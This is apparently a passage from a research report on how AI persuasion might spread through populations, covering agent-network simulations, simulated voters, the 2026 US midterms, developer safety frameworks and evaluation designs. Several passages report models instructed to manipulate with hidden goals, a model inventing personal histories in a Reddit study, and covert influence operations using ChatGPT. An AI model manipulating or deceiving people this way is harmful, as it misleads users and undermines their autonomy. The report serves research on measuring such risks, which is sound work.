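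The choice between simple and complex contagion models matters for predicting AI influence because both may fit last month's data equally well but give different predictions for next month's campaign. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012) noted that researchers had applied disease models to products, ideas and norms without knowing how accurately the models described their spread through networks. AI persuasion has not yet produced any real spread to which a model could be fitted.

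### Networks of language models

Some researchers use simulated people instead of epidemic models. They give a language model a description of a person, show it what other simulated people write, and ask for its opinion after every round. Unlike the susceptible, infected and recovered groups in an SIR model, these agents can argue, ignore each other or change the subject. Researchers can also rerun the simulation without the persuader, which is impossible with a real society.

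*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 such runs on networks of 18 to 42 agents, with ties copied from real Twitter users. In each run, one agent argued for a policy over ten rounds, and in half of the runs a second agent argued against it. The other agents read a feed and could post, comment, like or share. After each round, the researchers measured every agent's stance from the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

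With a single persuader, between 69% and 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved noticeably towards its side, compared with only 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two persuaders the pattern reversed, and the first persuader did better in the dense network. The researchers therefore conclude that density does not generally accelerate persuasion. However, only one of the five networks was dense, so something else about that network could be responsible.

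The study separated the effects of messages agents read directly from a persuader and messages relayed by other agents, a distinction that a reproduction number depends on. Despite the paper's title, most of the measurable influence was direct. When two persuaders competed, direct messages accounted for shifts of about 0.16 to 0.32 over ten rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Relayed messages from the opposing persuader accounted for 0.015 to 0.053, roughly a tenth as much, and relayed messages from the first persuader had even less effect.

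These findings are associations, because the researchers didn't randomize which agents read which messages. They also set each agent's starting opinion by its distance from the persuaders, so network position and initial views were correlated. In the runs with one persuader, most agents' opinions shifted, but agents that had seen more of the persuader's messages did not reliably shift further, which makes it harder to say what caused the shifts.

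The agents seldom said they had changed their minds. They reported reversing their view in only 0.18% of their messages and softening it in about 12%. If people behave similarly, a researcher who looks for AI influence by reading posts will miss most of it, but the study did not compare the agents with people.

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) proposes tracking how ideas spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by finding phrases of two to five words that several agents use and treating the earliest post containing each phrase as its source. But agents that run on the same model are likely to produce the same phrase without having read each other's posts, much as people who see the same news story may all post about it in the same week.

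### Simulated discussion groups

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should be free to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played all the group members, in groups of either four similar people or seven more varied ones. Over seven rounds, the members exchanged ratings and reasons with each other and, in most versions, with an AI assistant. The researchers measured how much the assistant changed the group's final average rating on a five-point scale.

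An assistant told to stay neutral changed the average by 0.07 points in mixed groups and 0.12 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push each other towards extremes and that a neutral voice limits this. An assistant told to disagree changed the average by 0.12 points in mixed groups, and by 0.21 if it also had the person's profile, including details such as religion.

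If that held for people, the same assistant would have nearly twice the effect in one kind of group as in the other, a difference that individual tests would miss. However, the measure ignores the direction of each difference, so the figures can't be added up into a population effect. The smaller numbers are also hard to interpret, because random variation between two runs would give a result above zero even if the assistant had no influence.

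Real people may also respond differently from simulated ones. In the simulation, a disagreeing assistant had about 70% more effect when it was given the person's profile. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 real participants, personal information added only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. A simulated person consists largely of a profile, so an argument written to suit that profile may work far better on the simulation than on a real person with the same religion and education.

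The choice of model mattered too. Grisold and Schneider ran all their simulations with a European, an American and a Chinese model, and the results were broadly similar on which kinds of assistant had the most influence. But for individual statements, the correlations between the models' results were only 0.30 to 0.38, so the predicted effect of an assistant on opinion about a particular policy could differ considerably between models.

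### How easily models follow a crowd

Agents need roughly human thresholds to show how an opinion spreads. In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured agents' thresholds by repeating two experiments that three of them had run with people. Participants chose between hypothetical energy policies or messaging apps after learning, among other things, what share of their friends supported or used each option. Hitz and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash the participants' demographic details and had the models choose between the same options.

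Friends influenced the models' choices far more than people's. For the energy policies, friends' support accounted for 13% of the weight in people's choices, 32% in Gemini's and 51% in GPT-3.5's. The models therefore tended to have lower thresholds than people. The team then simulated how support and adoption spread on 18 real networks. Replacing a fifth of the people with GPT-3.5 agents multiplied support for the energy policies by 1.14 and adoption of the messaging app by 2.22.

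Hitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents that take part in real networks might speed up contagion, and that researchers who use language models to predict contagion among people might overestimate it. The epidemic equations show that this overestimate could be serious. If simulated people were twice as easy to convince as real ones, a true R₀ of 0.6 would appear as 1.2. The simulation would then predict that 31% of the population adopts an opinion that in reality soon dies out.

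Newer models won't necessarily err in the same direction. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them and asked for a final answer. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when only a minority disagreed, whereas Gemini 1.5 Flash did so only when more than 70% disagreed. A small group could therefore convert a whole network of GPT-4o-mini agents, but not a network of Gemini agents.

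Gemini 1.5 Flash was also one of the two models that Hitz and colleagues found easier to sway than people. The difference may come from the task, since the agents in Hitz and colleagues' study chose something new, while Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's had to abandon an answer they had already given. In that case, a model has no single threshold that researchers could measure once and reuse. Human thresholds probably vary with the task too, but there is no reason to expect them to vary in the same way.

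### Voters who nearly always agree

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a safety evaluation from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, shows how far simulated voters can be from real ones. Ten recent models tried to reverse the attitude of a voter played by another language model, and succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. Success meant any movement in the intended direction, so many of these voters may not have changed sides. In a second test, the models tried to manipulate the voter's decision and succeeded between 65% and 94% of the time.

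Real people are much harder to persuade than simulated ones. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, conversations with leading chatbots won over about 14% of people on the minimum wage and 20% on college fees for immigrants. The tasks and measures differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues themselves blame a bias towards compliance. Developers train language models to please the user, and this tendency partly persists when a model plays a voter.

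Simulated voters may give in too often, and the two tests offer little evidence that these voters rank persuaders in the right order. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate of the ten models at shifting attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first in one test and came seventh in the other.

Liu and colleagues also trained two models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour to which GPT-4o had added reasoning and personality traits. The average shift in opinion fell by 62% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger. This training is useful for protecting AI agents from manipulation, but it doesn't make the models better stand-ins for people, because it rewarded them for holding their position rather than for matching how often people change their minds. The results show that a simulated voter's persuadability depends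 heavily on the model's training. A simulated electorate would have to match how many real voters change their minds, and which ones, before researchers could use it to predict the effect of a new chatbot.

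## What elections and influence operations show so far

The American midterms of November 2026 offer some evidence on whether AI has changed real elections, which simulated voters can't show. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none.

Tadepalli concludes from four pieces of evidence that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. First, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. Second, a campaign chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it texted. Third, polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI persuasion should have helped the Republicans beat their polls. Finally, covert foreign operations that used ChatGPT found no real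 audience.

This evidence makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is too coarse to distinguish a modest effect from none. Much of it also concerns videos rather than the conversations used in persuasion tests.

### AI-generated advertisements

The $187 million figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on AI-generated advertisements in 2024. But spending on political advertising of all kinds had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the identified AI advertisements made up less than 3% of the total.

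The $187 million is a minimum. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified AI use through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz says the team catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses. Either party could have used AI in many ads that the team did not count.

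The Republican share is also less certain than it looks. Deck reports that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups, while Tadepalli applies the 90% figure to spending. The two shares would differ if one party spent more per advertisement. An earlier count found that most of the spending was pro-Republican, so the Republican share is probably still the larger one.

A larger problem is that an AI-generated advertisement, like any other, can't answer a viewer's objection or supply another fact on request. In experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation added substantially to the effect of a written message.

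Without AI, campaigns would probably have run human-made advertisements instead. If an AI-made video and a human-made one each win 1,000 votes for the same money, switching to AI wins no extra votes. AI helps the campaign only if it makes advertisements more persuasive or cheaper to produce. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer human-made advertisements. This is some evidence that AI does not make advertisements more persuasive, though people can be persuaded by an advertisement they dislike.

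FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that some of these videos are meant to spread among online influencers who already support the candidate, which could bring in donations and followers. If so, the videos may not have been meant to win over voters, and could succeed without persuading any undecided ones.

### Chatbots that text voters

Campaign chatbots are closer to what researchers have tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that give a language model approved material and have it text voters. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used one because he wanted to hear from more people, though he is "personally pretty against AI." These chatbots record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

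Tadepalli cites the 1.7% reply rate from CBS News and adds that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

The reply rate was even lower in a 2026 race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%. If the chatbot persuaded one in ten of those who replied, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes. She won easily, and conversations on this scale could hardly have decided the race.

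These rates are strong evidence that exposure is a bottleneck. They resemble the response to the Facebook invitations that Chen and colleagues tested, where fewer than one person in a hundred had a conversation. The rates don't measure how persuasive the chatbots were once someone replied, and some people who never replied may have read the first message.

### What a polling error can hide

In Tadepalli's argument, only the polls concern the whole electorate. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculated that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average across the races and the national House vote. Polls since 1998 had typically missed by about 2.8 points in either direction. Both figures are in points of the lead between the parties, which changes by two points if 1% of voters switch sides.

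If polling misses follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average miss of 2.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 3.5. If AI persuasion shifted the lead towards the Republicans after the polls were taken, the polls' other errors must have exceeded 3.5 points to produce the same result. The table shows how often errors that large would occur by chance, and so what such data could rule out.

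| Late AI effect on the lead, towards Republicans | Other polling error required | Chance of an error at least that large, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 32% |
| 1 point | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 2 points | 5.5 points | 12% |
| 3.5 points | 7 points | 5% |
| 6.5 points | 10 points | Under 1% |

A late effect of more than about 3.5 points, which would require about 1.75% of voters to switch sides, is therefore unlikely. A one-point effect, which could decide a close race, fits the data nearly as well as no effect.

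The AI advertisements probably could not have had an effect large enough to show up in the polls. Chen and colleagues estimated that a video advertisement costs about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, $187 million would persuade about 1.9 million people. If 90% of them moved towards the Republicans and 10% towards the Democrats, the net gain would be 1.5 million votes. In an electorate of 120 million, that would shift the lead by 2.5 points if every persuaded voter switched sides. Even this generous estimate, which ignores diminishing returns from additional advertisements, is below the 3.5 points that the polls could rule out.

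The polls also already reflected much of any persuasion that took place. Voters in one of the most closely fought Senate races began seeing AI-generated advertisements in January, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. By 21 October, almost two weeks before election day, recorded spending had reached $137 million. A voter won over by an advertisement in September would have told a pollster so in October. A party beats its polls only through changes that happen after the interviews or that pollsters fail to measure.

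Morris attributes most of the 2026 polling error to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. This leaves less of the error for late changes of mind to explain.

Morris's data also show vote switching more directly. In the final poll, 9% of 2024 Trump voters who said they would definitely vote planned to back a Democrat for the House. In a survey of people who actually voted, the figure was 7%. The two-point drop, roughly 1% of the electorate, is consistent with late Republican persuasion, but it is within the margin of error and could easily be noise.

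### Where the money went

Comparing states may not be a better test, because campaigns don't choose where to advertise at random. The table shows the three Senate races where Morris reports the largest polling misses, with the Wesleyan Media Project's figures for advertising of all kinds from 12 to 25 October.

| State | Pro-Democratic share of late spending | Polls' underestimate of the Democrat |
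|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 93% | Almost 10 points |
| North Carolina | 84% | About 9 points |
| Texas | 33% | About 9 points |

Late advertising may not explain the Democrats' nine- or ten-point gains in the first two rows. Pro-Republican spending had dropped considerably in both states, and if Republican groups withdrew because they expected to lose, Democratic strength caused the imbalance in spending. In Texas, the Democrat beat the polls by about as much with a third of the spending.

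Tadepalli's inference from spending to effect has the same weakness, which would apply equally to advertisements made without AI. In early October, Senate advertising came to $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The Republicans still fell short of their polls, but that doesn't show that advertising lost them votes, because they might have done even worse without it.

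Even randomly choosing which states see AI advertisements would allow researchers to detect only large effects. Suppose the advertisements had run in a random half of 22 Senate races, and polling errors varied between states with a standard deviation of 5 points. Comparing the two halves would reliably detect an effect on a candidate's lead only if it were about 6 points or more.

### Covert operations with little audience

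The figures on foreign influence come from OpenAI, which has published reports since 2024 on covert operations that used its models. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo devised this scale in 2020 to classify how far an operation spreads. In category 1, posts stay within one community on one platform. In category 2, they either reach several communities on one platform or appear on several platforms without spreading further. Category 6 covers operations that provoke a policy response or call for violence.

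Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. Fake replies can make an opinion look popular, but only to real people who see them. Like the campaign chatbots, these operations seem to have had difficulty getting anyone to pay attention.

The Breakout Scale scores in OpenAI's reports are weaker evidence about AI persuasion in late 2026. The first report dates from May 2024, before most of the experiments in which AI out-persuaded people. OpenAI can report only operations that use its models and that its investigators catch, so an operator who runs a downloadable model on private computers would not appear in its reports. Successful operations may also be better at avoiding detection. The Breakout Scale measures how far posts spread, so an operation that changed many opinions within one online community would still score 1.

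Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen an AI account change anyone's mind. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they convinced anyone. That may be right, but casual observers would tend to get this impression even if some accounts were persuasive, because people notice the clumsy ones and mistake the convincing ones for humans.

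### Why researchers expect little effect, or more later

Simon sees getting people's attention as a major obstacle, which experimenters remove by paying participants to talk to a chatbot. Simon thinks changing an existing view is harder still, and expects both obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including efforts to talk people out of conspiracy theories or help them quit smoking. If so, a more persuasive model would add little unless its operator also found a better way to reach people. The reply rates from the midterms support this view.

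Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour. They expect the largest political effects to come from groups with few resources, which can use AI to produce material and monitor what others say more easily, and from governments that control AI development, which could build their preferred narratives into the models. An American midterm is a poor test of either prediction because well-funded campaigns already had writers and analysts, and no government controlled which models voters used.

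Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, gives real-world impressions more weight than the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI's skill at persuasion is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch includes attracting attention, building relationships and mass persuasion, which the experiments hardly test. If AI were as good as professionals at all of these, Linch would expect to see more of its effects by now.

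Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as persuasiveness. If persuading includes getting people to listen, a chatbot that 98% of voters ignore is a weak persuader, but it may still be more persuasive than an expert to someone who does listen. Linch's approach is reasonable for judging whether AI has already transformed politics, but less useful for detecting effects of a point or two, which both observers and polls miss.

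Linch also notes that experiments may not show everything a model can do. In an internal OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The same model reached the 98th percentile of users in the University of Zurich's Reddit study, where it could invent personal histories. The two percentiles use different measures and groups of people, so the gap doesn't show how much the deception contributed. But researchers who bar a model from lying could underestimate what it would achieve for an operator who allows it.

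Those who expect AI influence to grow are thinking instead of voters who bring questions to chatbots. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask whether something ChatGPT told them about a candidate is true. Campaigns use a product called Campsight to monitor the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI give. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* advises candidates to publish clearer material on specific issues to influence those answers. It also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews, so a brief television appearance could keep reaching voters long after it airs.

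This route avoids the attention problem, since someone who asks about a candidate wants to read the answer. The chatbot could favour one side through its choice of facts, without arguing for anyone. For now the opportunities are limited because few chatbot conversations concern elections. Voters who ask a campaign whether ChatGPT is right are also evidently not accepting its answers without checking. The prediction depends on people using chatbots for politics much more than they do today.

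### When rival persuaders cancel

Most persuasion tests present only one side, whereas voters in a contested election hear from both. Political scientists have studied this difference using competing frames, messages that emphasise different aspects of the same issue. For example, one message might present an extremist group's rally as a matter of free speech, and another as a threat to public safety. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) found that a single frame pulled people towards its side, but people who saw both frames tended to follow their existing values.

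In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman varied the strength of competing frames and how often people saw them. Frames of similar strength largely offset each other, but a strong frame usually beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. If AI persuaders behave the same way, a party with a much stronger argument could keep its advantage even if both parties use the same chatbot.

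Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, found that when competing messages arrived weeks apart, people tended to give more weight to the latest. The rate at which AI persuasion fades gives a rough idea of how large this advantage could be. Suppose one party's chatbot moves a voter 10 points toward that party in early October, and the other party's chatbot moves the same voter 10 points the other way on the eve of the election. If a third of the first effect remains after a month, as Lin and colleagues found, the second party ends up ahead by about 6.7 points.

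Chatbots' persuasive effects can also cancel out across a population without anyone hearing both sides, if each party's chatbots win over equal numbers of the other party's voters. Tadepalli's data would look the same whether this happened or the chatbots persuaded nobody.

### When they do not cancel

One side may have better access to the technology. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were quicker to adopt AI for simulating voters' reactions and scanning social media, while many Democratic operatives were wary. In April, one Republican operative expected that AI agents would soon phone voters. Democrats seem to have the advantage in influencing what chatbots say about candidates. NOTUS looked at AI tools offered by right-leaning organisations and found none that collected chatbots' answers and advised candidates on them, as the Democrats' tools do.

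Differences in reach can matter even if both parties' chatbots are equally persuasive. If each chatbot moves the people it reaches by 5 points towards its party, and one party reaches 10% of voters while the other reaches 4%, average opinion moves (0.10 − 0.04) × 5 = 0.3 points towards the first party.

Even when both parties have equal access to AI, their persuasive effects may not cancel out if they depend on the same company's model. Suppose the model moves people 6 points when it argues for one party and 5 points when it argues for the other. If each party's chatbot reaches a fifth of the electorate, the average moves by 0.2 points towards the favoured party. Each party would still do better with its chatbot than without it, so neither would have an obvious reason to stop using it. The company could also create an imbalance by refusing one side's business.

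The same model may also answer voters' ordinary questions, and neither campaign controls those answers. Slanted answers would push everyone in one direction. Switching to a competitor might not remove the slant, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies slanted posts in similar directions. A government that controlled the only available models would face no rival persuader, which helps explain why Nyhan and colleagues single out state control.

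Some effects add up even when the parties are evenly matched. If both use AI to mobilise their own supporters, turnout rises, but the margin between them may stay the same. Fake videos from both sides can also reduce voters' trust in everything they see. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nate Persily is more worried that politicians will dismiss genuine recordings as fakes than that fakes will fool people. A general loss of trust could hurt both parties equally, in which case it would not show up in the gap between the polls and the result.

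## How to design persuasion evaluations that predict population effects

A well-designed experiment can separate a small AI effect from everything else that moves an election, which polls and vote counts can't do. But the tests that AI developers have described publicly mostly measure how one model affects one real or simulated person.

### What developers test now

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Companies that sign the code agree to assess their models for all four, but largely choose their own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that in experiments AI can be as persuasive as people, but that its use for manipulation in the real world was not yet widespread.

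In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. Its recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the tracked capabilities to those whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but a gradual change in public opinion doesn't fit the last criterion well. The company relies instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

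Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet Californian and European rules. It lists manipulation as a systemic risk and mentions election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, and in September its *Path to Astra* applied that framework to a new model's cybersecurity skills. The changes OpenAI promised to the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern security, monitoring and alignment.

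Google tests its models for manipulation before release. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a non-AI comparison but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold.

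Google's definition covers only people who interact with the model, so a model could pass the test and still have a large effect that spreads through their friends. Google also recommends relatively light security for models at this level, partly because it expects harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond. That expectation is probably right for most opinions, but it would be wrong for a norm that changes abruptly once a committed minority reaches a critical size, as in the naming experiment by Centola and colleagues.

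Other developers and researchers test different things. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Liu and colleagues treat persuasion as one of seven risk areas and measure it on simulated voters. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions, and found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had become worse. Willingness matters because a model that refuses to argue for a position won't persuade anyone of it, however skilled it is.

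### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine studies that measured these two things separately. The studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a view on a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one option. The others had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of this group and not to deceive the other half.

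A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet both versions changed more people's beliefs on policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions.

The instructions did help in some other comparisons. On investments, they led more people to strengthen a view they already held, and on supplements they led more people to switch sides. But appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while vilifying other people was associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone. Still, they are a good reason not to substitute a count of manipulative replies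 for testing people.

Success also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's views less often than the cards did. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so someone estimating a population effect in India should not multiply a British result by the number of Indian users.

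The choice of control group also affects how the results should be interpreted. The control group read cards that also argued for one side, so the study measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If users would otherwise have read something balanced, or nothing, the AI's effect on them could be larger than the measured effect. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that tests of individuals only partly address manipulation of groups or societies. King (2026), announcing the results in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

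### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice haven't asked it to persuade them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in such conversations. They made questions from 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and explanations of everyday things, then used them to simulate 6,000 conversations between five language models and users with 15 styles of reply. For comparison, some conversations included an instruction to be persuasive.

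Without that instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 highly rated human replies to the same posts. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human ones. In conversations about mental health, the models used encouragement more than any other technique.

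The near-100% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the definition of persuasion covers almost any reasoned answer. A doctor who gives a reason for taking a medicine would count, since that is an appeal to logic. Longer replies also have more room for at least one technique. The audit used simulated users and didn't measure whether anybody's opinion changed.

Recording which side each answer supports would be more useful for predicting a population effect, because effects on individual users add up only when the answers lean the same way. Poungpeth and colleagues' method could measure any shared lean if researchers asked about contested policies, repeated each question many times and scored the direction of the answers.

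### Measuring exposure and persistence

A company can count in its own logs how many users raise a subject. It should count people as well as conversations. Suppose 4% of users ask about a referendum in the month before the vote, an audit finds that 30% of the answers lean towards the same side, and a test shows that such an answer moves people 3 points. The average over all users then moves by

0.04 × 0.30 × 3 = 0.036 points.

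Outside researchers can do the audit without the company's help. To do the count, they would need access to the logs or chat histories shared by volunteers, who may not be typical users.

Companies could also measure exposure and effect together by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model. If one group got a version with less slant, they could survey both groups later to estimate the intent-to-treat effect without guessing how many people raised the subject.

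To measure persistence, researchers need a follow-up survey and a much larger sample, because halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 140 people per group. If only 15% of that effect remains at follow-up, detecting the remaining 1.5 points takes about 6,300 per group. Researchers who choose their sample size for the first survey alone will often be unable to tell at the second whether the effect has disappeared.

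Repeatedly surveying the same people could keep the topic on their minds. A safer design randomly assigns each participant to a single follow-up after a day, a month or several months, though this requires even more participants.

### Several sources and a rival

To find out whether several sources matter, researchers need to separate the number of sources from the number of messages. Four groups are enough.

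| Group | Apparent sources | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| One message | 1 | 1 |
| Repetition | 1 | 3 |
| Several sources | 3 | 3 |

The difference between the last two groups is the effect of hearing the same thing from more sources. The difference between one message and three from the same source is the effect of repetition. Song and colleagues used a similar design, but with small groups and no human sources. A better test would include different companies' chatbots and, with their agreement, participants' own friends.

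Such a test needn't be very large. In the earlier example, three sources persuade 27% of people if they act independently and 42% if they reinforce each other. The test needs about 270 people per group to distinguish these two cases, or somewhat more if people change sides without any persuasion.

Testing the effect of a rival persuader requires a different set of four groups, which hear from no chatbot, one in favour, one against, or both. Suppose the chatbot in favour raises support by 8 points and the one against lowers it by 6. If their effects add, support rises by 2 points among people who hear both. If support doesn't change, the weaker chatbot did better in direct competition than its separate result suggested.

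The most relevant comparison for a campaign is between people who talk to both parties' chatbots and people who talk only to the opponent's, because it shows what a party gains from its chatbot when the other side already has one. Researchers should also vary which chatbot people talk to last and how much time passes between the two conversations, since people tend to give more weight to the latest message.

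### Whether persuaded people tell anyone

An inexpensive first check is to ask participants two weeks after the conversation whether they have discussed the subject with anyone, and to ask the control group the same question. If the chatbot hardly increases such discussions, there is little opportunity for spillover.

If it does increase them, researchers can next recruit pairs of friends or housemates who both agree to take part. They measure both people's opinions, randomly assign half the pairs to have one member talk to the chatbot, and survey everyone again some weeks later. The spillover is the difference in opinion between the partners of people who talked to the chatbot and the corresponding partners in the control pairs.

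Suppose the chatbot moves its users 10 points and their partners 0.5 points, a twentieth as far. If users discuss the subject with four people on average, they pass on 0.2 points for every point they moved. If the effect keeps spreading at that rate, the multiplier is 1.25. This multiplier is probably too high, because users are likely to influence a housemate or best friend more than the other three people.

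Pairs also can't show what happens when several of a person's friends change their minds. To measure that, researchers have to study whole groups and vary the share of members assigned to use the AI.

### Randomizing in two stages

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a general method in *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008). They had vaccines in mind, which protect unvaccinated neighbours as well as the people who get them. For a persuasive chatbot, it would work like this:

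1. Recruit many groups whose members have little contact with other groups, such as villages or schools.
2. Assign each group at random to a level of coverage, the share of its members who will talk to the chatbot. Some groups might get 0%, some 10% and some 50%.
3. Within each group, choose that share of the members at random.
4. Survey everyone, including those who didn't talk to the chatbot.

The table applies this to groups of people like Ana, the hypothetical resident whose rating rises from 50 to 58 if she alone talks to the chatbot and to 60 if everyone does. Spillover grows in proportion to coverage.

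| Coverage | Average of people who talked to the chatbot | Average of people who did not | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 58.2 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| 50% | 59.0 | 51.5 | 55.25 |

At 50% coverage, the direct effect is the difference between people who talked to the chatbot and people in the same groups who didn't, 59 − 51.5 = 7.5 points. The spillover effect is the difference between people who didn't talk to it and people in groups where nobody did, 51.5 − 50 = 1.5 points. The total effect on a user is the sum of the two, 9 points.

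The fourth, which Hudgens and Halloran call the overall effect, compares the averages of whole groups. If a is the coverage, Y₁(a) the average of the people who talked to the chatbot and Y₀(a) the average of those who didn't, it is

a × Y₁(a) + (1 − a) × Y₀(a) − Y₀(0).

Here, the population effect of reaching half the population is 5.25 points. A test on strangers would find 8 points and predict half of that, 4 points.

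Testing several levels of coverage is worth the extra cost because it can reveal a critical size above which the effect jumps. If 10% coverage moves a group by 1 point and 20% moves it by 2, you would expect about 3 points at 30%. If the effect at 30% is actually 20 points, a pilot limited to low coverage would have missed most of it. Airoldi and Christakis varied coverage this way in Honduras.

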